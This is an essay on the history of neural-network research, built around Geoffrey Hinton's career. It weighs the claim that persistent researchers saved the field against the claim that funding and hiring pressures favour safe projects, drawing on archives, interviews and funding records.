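# Geoffrey Hinton's Unfashionable Decades and the Pressure on Researchers to Choose Safe Projects

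## What is claimed, and how academic research is paid for

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist and psychologist who has worked since 1972 on neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units that learn by adjusting the strengths of the connections. Almost everything people now call AI runs on them. For much of Hinton's career, most AI researchers thought neural networks were a dead end, and they lost favour twice, from the mid-1960s to the early 1980s and again from the mid-1990s to about 2010. In 2024 Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield of Princeton for work on them. People often cite his career to support two claims about science, that neural networks survived neglect because a few researchers refused to give up, and that grants and careers push everyone else toward conventional work.

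### The persistence claim

Hinton usually puts the point as advice. On 6 December 2024, in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he told young researchers that if an idea seems right to them but nobody else believes it, they should keep it until they have worked out why it is wrong. He added that most such ideas are wrong. In June 2025, on the podcast The Diary of a CEO (transcribed by The Singju Post), he gave the same advice about intuitions that other people call silly, and said he had "lucked out" with his own. He conceded that the advice fails for people with bad intuitions, but he thinks they will never achieve anything anyway and might as well follow it.

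Under the advice, a researcher who finds the mistake should quit, a condition that is easily lost in retelling. The advice is also meant for one person, while the persistence claim is about what happened to a whole field. The advice could therefore be sound even if neural networks would have come back without Hinton, or bad for most people even if he did rescue the field.

The National Academies' profile *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026) gives the familiar version of the story, in which symbolic AI (the rival approach, explained below) dominates computer science, Hinton's view is close to heresy, and "He kept going anyway." Readers can take from this a strong or a weak form of the persistence claim. The strong form is that if Hinton and a handful of others had quit, neural networks would have stayed dead, or at least stayed dead for decades longer. The weak form is that their persistence helped, by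 bringing the revival forward or by shaping it.

The strong form is much harder to support because it is about a history that never took place. Anyone defending it has to rule out the other ways neural networks could have recovered, and Hinton's own remarks support both sides. He told Tom Mitchell, in *Machine Learning*, a podcast of interviews with the field's pioneers, that the very few believers were Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio, Jürgen Schmidhuber, himself and some others, with nobody at MIT, Stanford or Berkeley. That makes it sound as though a few resignations could have ended the field. But he also told Mitchell that neural networks had mainly lacked data and computing power since the 1980s, and those were growing whether or not anyone believed in neural networks.

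Graham Taylor, a former PhD student of Hinton's, holds something like the weak form. In the early 2000s Hinton found a way to train networks with more layers than before. Researchers dropped the method within a few years, once graphics chips made it unnecessary. Taylor told Physics Today (*Nobel Prize highlights neural networks' physics roots*, 2024) that it is arguable whether the chips would have come along anyway. He was surer that the excitement had drawn in students and new ideas, and that events would have gone differently without it.

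### The pressure claim

The pressure claim is that grants, publication and hiring move researchers from risky or unusual projects to safe, conventional ones. It also has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, these rewards outweigh scientists' own judgement about what is promising and largely determine what a field works on. In the weak form, they shift some choices at the margin. Both forms are about thousands of people, and Hinton's testimony can be only one example. He recalled in the Nobel interview, for instance, that mainstream AI researchers more or less refused to let neural-network papers into their journals.

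Neither claim implies the other. Even if persistence did save neural networks, reviewers and hiring committees may have behaved reasonably. Hinton told interviewers at the University of Edinburgh in June 2024 that neural networks did not work very well for a long time, and a committee could have rejected work on them for that reason without any special preference for safe projects. Even if pressure toward safe work is real and strong, neural networks could have come back without stubborn believers, once computers were fast enough for newcomers to try the old methods again. The two claims are also in slight tension. If the pressure were overwhelming, nobody could have made a living from neural networks in the bad years, but Hinton held paid research posts through most of them.

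People discuss Hinton because he turned out to be right. Researchers who held just as firmly to ideas that failed are not interviewed as Nobel laureates, and drawing lessons only from the winners is survivorship bias.

The pressure claim also treats "safe" and "conventional" as the same thing. A safe project is very likely to give a publishable result, while a conventional project follows the field's accepted approach. Adding a few rules to a working rule-based program in 1985 was both. Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to write down everyday common sense by hand as symbolic rules, used conventional methods but was extremely risky. Training a small neural network on a small set of images in 1995 was unconventional but fairly safe, because specialist journals would take the paper. So a finding that reviewers mark down novelty is evidence of pressure toward conventional work, but it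 may not be evidence of pressure to avoid risk.

### Neural networks and symbolic AI

Each unit in a neural network receives numbers from other units, multiplies each by the strength, or weight, of the connection it came through, adds up the results and outputs a number of its own. Units are usually arranged in layers. In a bird-recognising network described on the podcast StarTalk, the first layer might respond to edges, a later one to a beak and a still later one to a whole head. Programmers don't write these detectors. They emerge during training, which is a long series of small changes to the weights. On The Diary of a CEO, Hinton gave the example of a connection that used to give 2.4 "votes" for switching another unit on and now gives 2.5.

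It is hard to know which weights to change. Physics Today gives the example of a network that labels a rabbit "turtle." The network may have trillions of weights, and some of them caused the mistake. Backpropagation finds them by working backward from the error. The programmer first defines a number that measures how far the answer is from the right one. The method then uses the chain rule of calculus to compute how much a tiny change in each weight would alter that number, and moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces it.

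A network with two weights is enough to see this. Call them A and B. The input is 1, A is 2.4 and B is 2. The middle unit computes 1 × 2.4 = 2.4, and the output is 2.4 × 2 = 4.8. Suppose the right answer is 5.8, so the output is too low by 1. Raising B by a tiny amount raises the output 2.4 times as much, because B multiplies 2.4. Raising A by a tiny amount raises the output twice as much, because whatever A adds must still pass through B. (This is the backward step: there is no way to work out A's share of the error without going through B.) Now move each weight by its effect, times the shortfall of 1, times a small step size, say 0.05:

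- A goes up by 2 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.10, from 2.4 to 2.5.
- B goes up by 2.4 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.12, from 2 to 2.12.

The output is now 2.5 × 2.12 = 5.3, and the shortfall has halved. Real training repeats this over many examples, because the same weights have to work well for all of them. Real units also apply a curved function to their sum, which has to be smooth enough for calculus to work on it, unlike the on-off function used in the earliest networks.

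Hinton did not invent backpropagation, and he told Mitchell that several other groups had. In 1986 he and his colleagues showed that a network trained with it could learn useful representations on its own. In a very small demonstration, he turned some family trees into 112 statements of the form person, relation, person. He trained a network on 104 of them to supply the last term and kept 8 back as a test. The network learned to represent each person by features such as nationality, generation and branch of the family, none of which he had put in.

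A symbolic AI program would handle the same family trees differently. Its programmer would store facts ("Anna is Ben's mother") and rules ("a parent's brother is an uncle"), and the program would derive new facts from them. The journalist Robert Wright (2026), who interviewed Hinton in 1983 when hardly anyone outside the field had heard of him, called this the "top-down" approach. He compared it to a mathematician turning a real problem into notation and working out the answer. The approach had successes, such as IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011 using rules that programmers had written for language and logic. Hinton grants that rule-based methods could also learn his family trees, but he thinks neural networks have the advantage when rules have exceptions, because they can weigh conflicting evidence.

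Researchers using the two methods disagreed about where to start. Symbolic researchers began with reasoning, while neural-network researchers, Hinton told the political scientist Yascha Mounk, wanted to understand perception and movement first and reasoning later. The disagreement was heated enough that people saw neural networks and AI as opposing camps, Hinton recalled in WNYC Studios' *How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*.

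The main dates are these:

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1958 | Frank Rosenblatt publishes his paper on the perceptron, a neural network that learns to sort patterns into categories |
| 1969 | Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert publish *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such networks cannot do |
| 1972 | Hinton begins his PhD at Edinburgh |
| 1982 | John Hopfield publishes a neural network that works as a memory |
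| 1986 | David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams publish their backpropagation paper in *Nature* |
| 2012 | Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton cut the error rate in an image-recognition contest from about 25% to about 15% |
| 2024 | Hopfield and Hinton share the Nobel Prize in Physics |

### Who pays, and for what

Universities usually pay all or most of a professor's salary, but professors have to find money elsewhere for students, assistants, equipment and computing time. A professor who needs only a desk and a modest computer can therefore pursue unpopular research for years with little outside support, while one who needs a laboratory cannot.

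The most common source of research money is the project grant. A researcher writes a plan with a budget, the funder sends it to other researchers for peer review, and the best-scoring plans get money for perhaps three to five years. Reviewers ask whether the plan is feasible, and the easiest way to persuade them is to show early results, which favours safe projects that are already partly done. The way funders combine scores can also favour conventional projects. Committee members at the US National Institutes of Health score applications from 1, the best, to 9, and the agency averages the scores. In a committee of five, a proposal that four members score 1 and the fifth scores 7 averages 2.2, and loses to one that all five score 2. The four supporters cannot offset the 7 because no score is better than 1. Proposals that break with a field's usual approach seem the most likely to split a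 committee like this.

Some agencies rely instead on programme managers, who choose a problem and pick the teams to work on it. The best-known example is DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. A manager can fund an idea that any committee would reject, but can also shut an approach out of a whole programme. Managers also like measurable progress, which favours safe projects, though measurement can help outsiders too. Hinton told Mitchell that neural networks succeeded at speech recognition before vision partly because DARPA had paid for large collections of speech data in order to compare speech systems. Neural networks were later trained on those collections.

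People-based funding supports a researcher for several years without binding them to a fixed plan, so they can change direction or fail without breaking a promise to the funder. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, funds biomedical scientists this way. The weak point is selection, because the funder has to judge people on their record, and a record of steady publication may come from years of safe projects. The prospect of a renewal review can also make researchers cautious again.

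PhD students and postdocs (researchers on short contracts after the PhD) do much of the actual work. In *Geoffrey Hinton*, K. R. Callaway's 2026 interview for Scientific American, Hinton said that really revolutionary innovations typically come from graduate students in well-informed groups at leading universities. Students and postdocs also have the least protection. A supervisor's project grant often pays for a student's post, so the student has to work to the grant's plan. A postdoc on a two-year contract has to show results in about one year, when the next round of applications starts. Some still resist, as Hinton did when he spent his PhD arguing with a supervisor who wanted him to switch to symbolic AI.

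Universities usually decide whether to grant tenure, a permanent post, about six years into a professor's job, based on publications and letters from outside experts. A project that needs eight years will not be finished by then. Tenure protects the professor's salary, but the professor still needs grants for everything else. Hiring decisions can favour conventional work even when risk is not a concern. Hinton told Mitchell that around 2012 or 2013 his own department at Toronto refused a job to Ruslan Salakhutdinov, one of his best former students, because the AI group thought it already had its quota of neural network researchers and too few people in other branches of AI. If his dating is right, the refusal came at about the time of the image-recognition result, when neural networks were becoming a fairly safe choice.

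These claims need different kinds of evidence. Archives and interviews can establish who worked on neural networks, who paid them and what reasons they gave, although people looking back over forty years know how things turned out. Counts of papers and conference attendance can show whether and when the field emptied, but not why. No document settles the strong persistence claim directly. The nearest substitute is evidence that other people were ready to do the same work, or did it independently. For the pressure claim, a formal model can show that certain rewards would lead a sensible researcher to choose safe projects, but not whether real rewards work that way. An experiment in which reviewers score proposals that differ only in novelty can show whether novelty itself changes the scores, at least for those reviewers and proposals. Career records cover thousands of real people, but researchers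 who pick unusual topics probably differ from their colleagues in other ways too. Comparisons between funders have the same problem, because a funder that offers freedom also chooses who gets it.

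## Archives and interviews on the first decline, 1958 to 1986

The fullest first-hand evidence about the first decline is in Olazaran's PhD thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), which draws on interviews with 42 people and letters from four others. He did most of the interviews in the United States between October and December 1989. The interviewees include Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who attacked neural networks in the 1960s, several engineers who had built them, and two officials who had handled the Navy's funding for them. Frank Rosenblatt, the inventor of the perceptron, had died in 1971, and his colleague David Block had also died, so their side has to come from old papers and from people who knew them. Hinton is not on the list of interviewees.

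By 1989 neural networks were popular again, and this probably affected what people remembered. In 1981, with the field still out of favour, Minsky told The New Yorker that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons before 1969, but "our book put a stop to those." Eight years later he told Olazaran that people had been getting worried by 1965, and that the perceptron project was "really dead" by the time a leading group in California switched to symbolic AI. Both accounts may be partly true, but each was the more convenient one for Minsky to give at the time.

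Olazaran belonged to a school of sociology which holds that scientists can always, in principle, challenge an experiment or a proof, so a dispute ends only when one side runs out of the money, colleagues and arguments it needs to continue. On this view, people agree that the winners were technically superior only after the dispute is over, so that superiority cannot explain why it ended. This theory helps readers avoid judging Minsky and Papert's 1969 book by its later reputation. But it also rules out in advance a fairly obvious explanation, that people gave up on neural networks because they couldn't get them to work. Several of his interviewees told him more or less that, and he quotes them at length, so a reader can use the testimony without accepting the theory.

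In a 1996 article in Social Studies of Science, Olazaran criticized the "official interpretation," in which Minsky and Papert showed that further progress was impossible and that researchers had to abandon the approach. He thinks this version won because symbolic AI had by then become an established field with its own money and authority. There had been plenty of room for disagreement among the researchers involved. A 2020 essay in Triple Ampersand describes this gap with two terms from Olazaran and the sociologist Trevor Pinch, the "official-history mode" and the "research-area mode."

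### The quarrel over the perceptron

Rosenblatt was a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, and the Office of Naval Research paid for his project. In July 1958 he and Marshall Yovits of that office presented the perceptron to the press in Washington. In a simulation on an IBM computer, the perceptron learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right of a field, and got 97 out of 100 right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Rosenblatt later compared the press to "a pack of happy bloodhounds," but the Times also reported that he had predicted later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names.

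Rosenblatt then built the Mark 1, which filled a room. It had a 20-by-20 grid of light sensors and 512 "association units," each wired at random to up to 40 sensors. The association units fed eight output units. Only the connections between the association and output units could change, and electric motors turned the dials that held their values, or weights. Rosenblatt proved that if any setting of these weights would sort a set of patterns correctly, his learning rule would find one in a finite number of steps. Minsky did not believe this at first, and later said he had "a tremendous admiration" for Rosenblatt for guessing it. For some tasks, however, no such setting exists.

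Minsky and Rosenblatt had been classmates at the Bronx High School of Science, and people in computing remembered their arguments at conferences as entertainment. Money was part of the quarrel. Minsky told Olazaran that perceptron researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines" when he and Papert set out, around 1963, to work out what such machines could do. Papert wrote in 1988 that there had been "some hostility" behind the work, and that he and Minsky had thought perceptrons were using up funds and effort. Symbolic researchers could also decide what counted as AI. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman left neural networks out of *Computers and Thought* (1963), the main early collection of AI papers, saying that progress in them was "barely discernible."

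### What Minsky and Papert proved

The result that most people associate with *Perceptrons* (1969) is that a network with one layer of weights cannot compute "exclusive or," or XOR. XOR is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the inputs have weights w1 and w2, and the output unit fires when the weighted sum exceeds a threshold t. To compute XOR, the unit has to meet four conditions:

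- With both inputs off, the sum is 0 and the unit must stay off, so t ≥ 0.
- With only the first input on, it must fire, so w1 > t.
- With only the second input on, it must fire, so w2 > t.
- With both on, it must stay off, so w1 + w2 ≤ t.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w1 + w2 > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w1 + w2 > t. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights and threshold satisfies all the conditions.

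A network can compute XOR with one extra unit between the inputs and the output. This unit fires only when both inputs are on, and it connects to the output with a weight of −2. Each input connects directly to the output with a weight of 1, and the output has a threshold of 0.5. With one input on, the output unit receives 1 and fires. With both on, it receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and stays off. This was known before 1969. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used XOR to illustrate the limits of one-layer networks and pointed out that networks with more layers could compute any such function. He added that nobody had found a general way to train the middle layers.

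Minsky and Papert's own theorems were more ambitious. XOR is the smallest case of parity, the problem of determining whether the number of active points on a grid is odd. They proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one association unit is connected to every point on the grid. In the Mark 1, no unit was connected to more than a tenth of the points. An engineer could wire one unit to all of them, but that would give up the perceptron's attraction, which was that it combined many small local observations.

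Minsky and Papert found the same kind of problem with connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece. The simplest version of the proof is almost the same as the XOR argument. Suppose each association unit sees only a small patch of the grid, and take four long figures that differ only at the ends. The first is in two pieces. Changing either end joins it up, but changing both leaves it in two pieces. No unit sees both ends, so each change adds its own fixed amount to the total that reaches the output. Call the starting total s, the two additions a and b, and the threshold t. To class the first three figures correctly, the perceptron has to satisfy s ≤ t, s + a > t and s + b > t. The first and third inequalities make b positive, so s + a + b is also more than t, and the perceptron wrongly classes the last figure as connected.

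Minsky and Papert pointed out that an ordinary computer program could easily answer both questions, and needed very little memory to determine connectedness, so perceptrons compared poorly with symbolic AI.

All these theorems are about networks with one layer of adjustable weights, and Minsky and Papert offered none for deeper networks. They saw no reason to think that the perceptron's virtues would survive the addition of layers, but they called it an important research problem to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile." They allowed that someone might yet find a powerful learning theorem. Many readers seem to have taken the guess as part of the proof. In 1988 Papert blamed the culture of AI for this, saying the field had used the book as proof that neural networks were "universally bad." But he and Minsky had also written in the book of a "therapeutic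 compulsion" to dispel a misconception, which did little to encourage a narrow reading.

Block, a mathematician, replied for Rosenblatt's group in a 1970 review. He argued that parity and connectedness were strange tests for a model of human perception, because people fail them too. Nobody can see at a glance whether the number of dots in a newspaper photograph is odd or even. The cover of *Perceptrons* shows two patterns, one connected and one not, and Block said it was virtually impossible to tell by eye which was which. He also complained that Minsky and Papert had treated the one-layer machine as the "final structure" when its builders regarded it as a "temporary handhold." Deeper networks, and networks with feedback, were still mostly unexplored.

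Both points are fair, but Block had no method for training the deeper networks. He admitted that work on them had been difficult and said their possibilities might become clear once the mathematics was available. A funder in 1970 therefore had to choose between a pessimistic guess and a hopeful one about these networks, while symbolic AI had working programs.

### Two groups that left and one that stayed

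The decline began well before the book came out. The United States had three main neural network projects in the early 1960s, and by about 1966 two of them had turned to other work.

One was at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in Menlo Park. Rosenblatt had more or less recruited the group around 1959, while touring laboratories to find engineers who could build a better adjustable weight than his motors. The Office of Naval Research gave Charles Rosen and Ted Brain a little money, and the US Army gave them a much larger contract from April 1960. Their machine, Minos, stored 6,600 weights in magnetic cores. It did not do very well. In one test, the group trained it on 75 slides of military map symbols, and after 75 passes it still made about five mistakes per pass on those same slides. The test ended because the projector broke.

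The Army contract ran out in January 1966. Rosen told Olazaran that it had been "getting harder to do a little more each time." Nils Nilsson, the group's theorist, thought they had gone about as far as they could. The group hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach them LISP, the standard programming language of symbolic AI, and spent three or four months discussing what to do next. They decided to build a mobile robot, later named Shakey, which would plan its movements using symbolic descriptions of the room around it. Rosen said it took a year and a half to two years to sell the idea to ARPA, as DARPA was then called, because some of the people he had to convince disliked perceptrons and knew his group's background. He thought the official who finally backed the robot did so for foolish reasons, hoping for a mechanical spy.

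This is about the clearest case in the interviews of a group changing its approach to suit its funders, but funding was not the only reason. Nilsson said that learning LISP had begun to be more interesting than neural networks, and the group had run out of ideas as well as money.

Money plays little part in Bernard Widrow's account of why he turned from multilayer neural networks to adaptive filters. In 1960 Widrow, at Stanford University, and his student Marcian Hoff devised a learning rule that changes each weight in proportion to the error. They used it to train networks of up to 1,000 weights with one adjustable layer, then tried to train networks with two. Widrow recalled that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded." Meanwhile the same rule, applied to a single unit without its on-off threshold, worked well in adaptive filters, which adjust themselves to remove unwanted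 signals. With one thing making him happy and the other frustrating him, he asked Olazaran, "So guess which direction you are going?" Widrow used the rule for antennas that learned to ignore jamming, and engineers at Bell Laboratories used it for telephone lines.

Widrow linked the change to Hoff's departure for the chip company Intel, "about 1965 or 1966," but Intel did not exist until 1968. Something Widrow did at the time is better evidence of how the climate changed. He and Hoff had called their unit the adaline, for "adaptive linear neuron." After neural networks lost favour, Widrow's group kept the name but said it stood for "adaptive linear element."

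Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons at Cornell University in Ithaca, where he had moved in 1959. He also worked on the transfer of memory between rats and the detection of planets around other stars. His last big plan was a perceptron called Tobermory, after the talking cat in a story by Saki. It would see a mouse run across the room and say so aloud. Yovits told Olazaran that Rosenblatt could never get a security clearance because of his part in a peace movement during the Korean War, though the Navy managed to fund him anyway. Rosenblatt died in a sailing accident on his 43rd birthday, in July 1971.

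Rosenblatt's funding in the later 1960s is hard to establish. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research from the mid-1950s to the early 1980s, said the office could give about $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. Rosenblatt failed to get that kind of money from ARPA or the National Science Foundation, and Denicoff was sure this was well before the 1969 book. But Richard O'Brien, who headed the biology division at Cornell, said in a 1971 tribute that only a few years earlier Rosenblatt had enjoyed "hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in research grants." O'Brien may have been adding up grants from several agencies, including those for the rat research. He was also speaking at a memorial, and Denicoff was remembering events from two decades earlier.

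O'Brien blamed the loss on the Mansfield amendment, a clause in the Pentagon's budget for 1970 that allowed the military to support research only if it was directly relevant to a military need. The amendment may well have ended Rosenblatt's remaining grants, which O'Brien said "melted like summer snow." It cannot have caused the field's decline, because SRI and Widrow had left years earlier. Growth in American science funding had also been slowing since about 1965.

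O'Brien, a senior university administrator, also said in 1971 that Rosenblatt would never, "as prudent professors do," pick a small problem that should give results in a year or two. Rosenblatt usually chose problems that were unlikely to yield for ten or twenty years, and ignored the damage this could do him. O'Brien regarded prudent professors as the norm, and his description is very close to the claim that researchers are under pressure to choose safe projects.

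### Money or a missing method

The engineers mostly blamed the method. All three groups tried and failed to train networks with more than one adjustable layer. Rosenblatt had included the problem in a published list of open questions in 1962, and Rosen called it the "most critical" one and said everybody was aware of it. The Army had supported SRI for nearly six years, so lack of money does not explain that group's failure. A funder looking at Minos in 1966 had ordinary reasons to stop funding it, whether or not they were prejudiced in favour of symbolic AI.

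There is a good case that money contributed to the decline too. According to the sociologist James Fleck, whom Olazaran cites, ARPA provided about 75% of American AI funding in the ten years from 1964. Most of that money, and the large computers, went to a few centres, mainly MIT, Carnegie and Stanford. The SRI group had no digital computer until June 1964, so until then it had to build its ideas in hardware instead of trying them out in software. Denicoff thought that Rosenblatt lost out because he offered no practical benefit. This does not fit well with ARPA's emphasis on basic research in the early 1960s, when it was funding programs that proved theorems. It seems more likely that the agency had already chosen the researchers it would fund.

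Olazaran favors money and allies as the explanation for the decline. Yovits and Denicoff both doubted that larger grants would have made much difference, but they had some reason to think so because they were the funders who had not given them. Even Minsky and Papert disagreed about what had been possible. Papert told Olazaran that the backpropagation experiments of 1986 were so small that anyone could have run them in the 1960s without much funding. Minsky thought that even in 1970 the computers were perhaps too slow and expensive.

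In the early 1970s Paul Werbos, a PhD student in applied mathematics at Harvard, devised what was essentially backpropagation. He recalled taking the idea to Minsky in 1970 or 1971. The method needs smooth units, but the units of the 1960s were on-off. Werbos argued that the output of real neurons varies over a continuous range, so modellers could use calculus. By his account, Minsky replied that every modeller knew neurons were on-off and that the work was not promising. Werbos's thesis committee was also uneasy, and he got his doctorate in 1974 by applying the method to political forecasting, with only passing remarks about neural networks.

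This is Werbos's version, and he had a grievance. But Minsky confirmed part of it without knowing that Olazaran was interested in it. While arguing that the field had lacked good ideas rather than money, Minsky tried to remember someone who had thought of backpropagation early, and was delighted when Olazaran suggested Werbos. He said he had considered the method impractical because it learned slowly and would probably get stuck on poor solutions. So by the early 1970s the technical obstacle was no longer quite the one that had stopped Widrow. A method existed, but one of the few people with the standing to promote it thought it would not work well enough, and he had co-written the book it undercut.

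### The Lighthill report

In 1973 the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill reviewed AI research for Britain's Science Research Council, which had to decide what to fund. Cuts followed his report, mainly in robotics, and people often remember it as having ended AI research in Britain. Its relevance to neural networks is different.

Lighthill divided the field into advanced automation, robotics, and the use of computers to study the central nervous system. He thought automation would succeed if it stayed close to its engineering applications, and work on the nervous system if it stayed close to psychology and neurobiology. Robotics was meant to connect the two, and he wanted them to absorb it. Fleck read this as a refusal to let AI exist as a field of its own. Symbolic AI depended on being such a field, while most people still working on neural networks in Europe were already attached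 to psychology or the study of the brain, so the advice harmed them much less.

Olazaran takes Lighthill's attention to brain-related work as a sign that neural networks had survived better in Britain than in the United States. Researchers who kept working on them in the 1970s included David Willshaw in Britain, Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, Stephen Grossberg and James Anderson in the United States, and Shun-ichi Amari and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan. Few of them thought of themselves as doing AI, and most were far from the well-funded centres. Hinton was then a student at Edinburgh, which had a robotics project of the kind Lighthill disliked.

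### How the revival began

In 1979 Hinton and Anderson organised a small meeting in La Jolla, near San Diego. Anderson told Olazaran that its purpose was to connect people who were doing similar work without knowing it. David Rumelhart, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, remembered the neural network researchers of the time as isolated and "pretty much not very visible." In 1981 he and others at San Diego formed the Parallel Distributed Processing (PDP) group, named after the idea that many simple units work at once and that knowledge is spread across the connections between them. Members met with a few outsiders about once a year until 1984. Jerome Feldman, a computer scientist who attended, called it "a kind of revolutionary cell."

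The membership matters for the persistence claim because several leading members were new to neural networks. Rumelhart, James McClelland and Donald Norman had grown dissatisfied with their symbolic work on memory and language. Rumelhart had taught courses on both *Perceptrons* and a collection of symbolic AI papers that Minsky edited in 1968, and had taken the symbolic approach in his own research. He switched because he could not get symbolic models to handle the loose, flexible knowledge that people use to interpret everyday situations. John Hopfield, whose 1982 network brought in many physicists, was also new to the subject. Robert Hecht-Nielsen, a neural network engineer, estimated that by the start of 1986 about a third of the people in the field had come in through Hopfield or one of his early converts. The believers of the 1970s kept the subject alive and called the meeting, but much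 of the energy came from people who joined later.

The San Diego group's money came from the System Development Foundation, a private foundation in California, and the Office of Naval Research, which had paid for Rosenblatt's perceptron about 25 years earlier. Thomas McKenna of the Navy office later pointed out that it had supported the group when nobody could be sure the work would succeed. He had an interest in saying so, but the dates support him. Werbos said that in 1981 he had asked Charles Smith, a mathematician then at MIT, for support to apply his method to neural networks. According to Werbos, Smith told him the idea was workable but that he was "not the right person" because he was a civil servant. Smith then moved to the foundation and helped to finance the San Diego group. Rumelhart said firmly that he had never heard of Werbos until well after he and his colleagues had published.

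In 1985 David Ackley, Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski published the Boltzmann machine, a network with random elements, based on an analogy with statistical physics, that could train units between the input and the output. In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published their work on backpropagation. They had derived it by extending Widrow and Hoff's rule to several layers and replacing the on-off units with smooth ones. The group's two volumes of papers came out the same year and introduced most newcomers to the field. Minsky and Papert called them the "connectionist manifesto."

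The 1986 work did not contain the powerful theorem that Minsky and Papert had said might turn up. Rumelhart and his colleagues could not guarantee that backpropagation would find a solution, and reported only that it had worked in their tests. Minsky and Papert said in 1988 that many of their conclusions still stood, and they were right about the theorems. This time the objection did not stop people from using the method. DARPA had never paid for Rosenblatt's large machines, and it began to support neural networks only after these results came out.

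## Hinton's own account, checked against his jobs and funders

Hinton has told the story of his early career many times, most fully in an interview on 14 June 2024 with Vassilis Galanos and two colleagues, who were collecting a history of AI at the University of Edinburgh. He was 76, had already won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and would win the Nobel four months later. Three weeks after the interview, he updated his *Curriculum Vitae* (2024), which gives his posts by the month and most of his grants to the dollar, so much of the story can be checked. He wrote the CV himself, though, and it leaves out any grants he applied for and did not get.

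### Edinburgh and Sussex

Hinton's supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, had once believed in neural networks. He was an eminent chemist who took them up at about 40 and worked with David Willshaw on using them as memories, but he gave them up at about the time Hinton arrived, in 1972. Hinton attributes this partly to a thesis by Terry Winograd, whose symbolic program could follow English instructions to move blocks around in a simulated world. Longuet-Higgins also liked neat mathematics and disliked probabilities. Hinton had come with a plan for LUDWIG, a system that would learn language with no built-in grammar, but he first had to get neural networks working.

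By Hinton's account, he and Longuet-Higgins argued at almost every meeting until Hinton had nearly finished his thesis. In 2017 he told the Globe and Mail that they had a shouting match every week. In 2024 he said that some of the meetings were calmer, and that Longuet-Higgins listened, understood what he was doing and told him it was the wrong approach. Hinton kept promising to switch to symbolic AI if he couldn't make neural networks work in six months, then asking for six more. He thinks it was lucky that he never said it would take fifty years.

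Hinton now believes he survived as a student only because his father, an entomologist, was a Fellow of the Royal Society, as Longuet-Higgins was, and getting rid of a fellow member's son would have been embarrassing. He calls this white privilege. As further evidence he tells a story from about 1975, when Longuet-Higgins asked for help with a program that analysed music. Hinton suggested a fix, and Longuet-Higgins asked in amazement how he could do this when he couldn't do anything else. The remark suggests that Longuet-Higgins doubted Hinton as well as his method, but it isn't evidence that the Royal Society connection protected him. There are more ordinary explanations for Hinton's survival. Longuet-Higgins knew the subject at first hand, Hinton was one of the group that moved with him to Sussex around 1974, and Hinton told Mitchell that Longuet-Higgins was very helpful in the end. Longuet-Higgins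 died in 2004, so his side of the story is missing.

The other students objected that neural networks couldn't do recursion. A recursive procedure calls itself partway through a task, so it has to remember where it was in order to continue afterwards. Most AI researchers at Edinburgh thought recursion was the essence of intelligence. The obvious way to do it in a neural network is to make a new copy of the units for every call, but Hinton thought this was absurd as a model of the brain. He reused the same units and stored their earlier state in a separate short-term memory, so the network could recover it later. He tested this by having the network draw capital letters. He defined an I as a T with an extra stroke across the bottom, so the network had to put the I aside, draw the T, then recall the I and finish it.

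Hinton got his neural network to do recursion on a machine with 192 kilobytes of memory that about 40 people shared. When he described it in 1973, in his first talk to the research group, people wondered why anyone would bother, since the programming language they all used did recursion easily. Their objection was fair, because nobody knew how to train units in the middle of a network, and Hinton had to specify by hand what every group of units should do at every step. But they had earlier told him it was impossible, and they lost interest once he did it.

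He had ordinary setbacks too. He extended Rosenblatt's proof about perceptrons to units with more than two states and wrote it up as his first paper. When he looked for references to add, he found the same extended proof in a book by Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute.

Hinton's persistence in these years was also less steady than short versions of his story suggest. *The AI superstars at Google, Facebook, Apple* (Onstad, 2018) describes him as depressed and ambivalent about his studies until a weekend of group therapy, where each person had to announce what they really wanted and he heard himself shout that he wanted a PhD. He told Mitchell that after finishing his thesis he dropped out and taught unpaid for a few months at a free school for disturbed children in London. His CV does not list the teaching, and its only gap is in late 1975, more than two years before he received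 the degree.

### The people who made room for him

Hinton said twice in the Edinburgh interview that everybody there except Willshaw thought neural networks were a waste of time. Near the end, Galanos mentioned that the acknowledgements in Hinton's 1970s thesis included Aaron Sloman, a philosopher. Hinton immediately said he should have mentioned Sloman, who had been a visiting fellow at Edinburgh, was one of the very few people who took him seriously, and later gave him a postdoc at Sussex. So "everybody" was an exaggeration, which Hinton corrected only after Galanos brought up the thesis.

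Steve Isard, who was in effect a postdoc with Longuet-Higgins, more or less took over as Hinton's adviser. Isard suggested he work on recognising handwritten characters, a simpler problem than language. Hinton says he spent many years on this, and his CV supports this, with journal papers on handwritten digits as late as 2001.

There were almost no jobs in AI in Britain after the Lighthill report. Hinton told Mitchell that there was a single faculty post in the country, which Alan Bundy got. In the Edinburgh interview he said that Harry Barrow got it, that Isard had applied for it, and that Bundy got it later. Both accounts describe a shortage, which also affected symbolic researchers. Hinton's friend Mark Steedman had to take a job in psychology.

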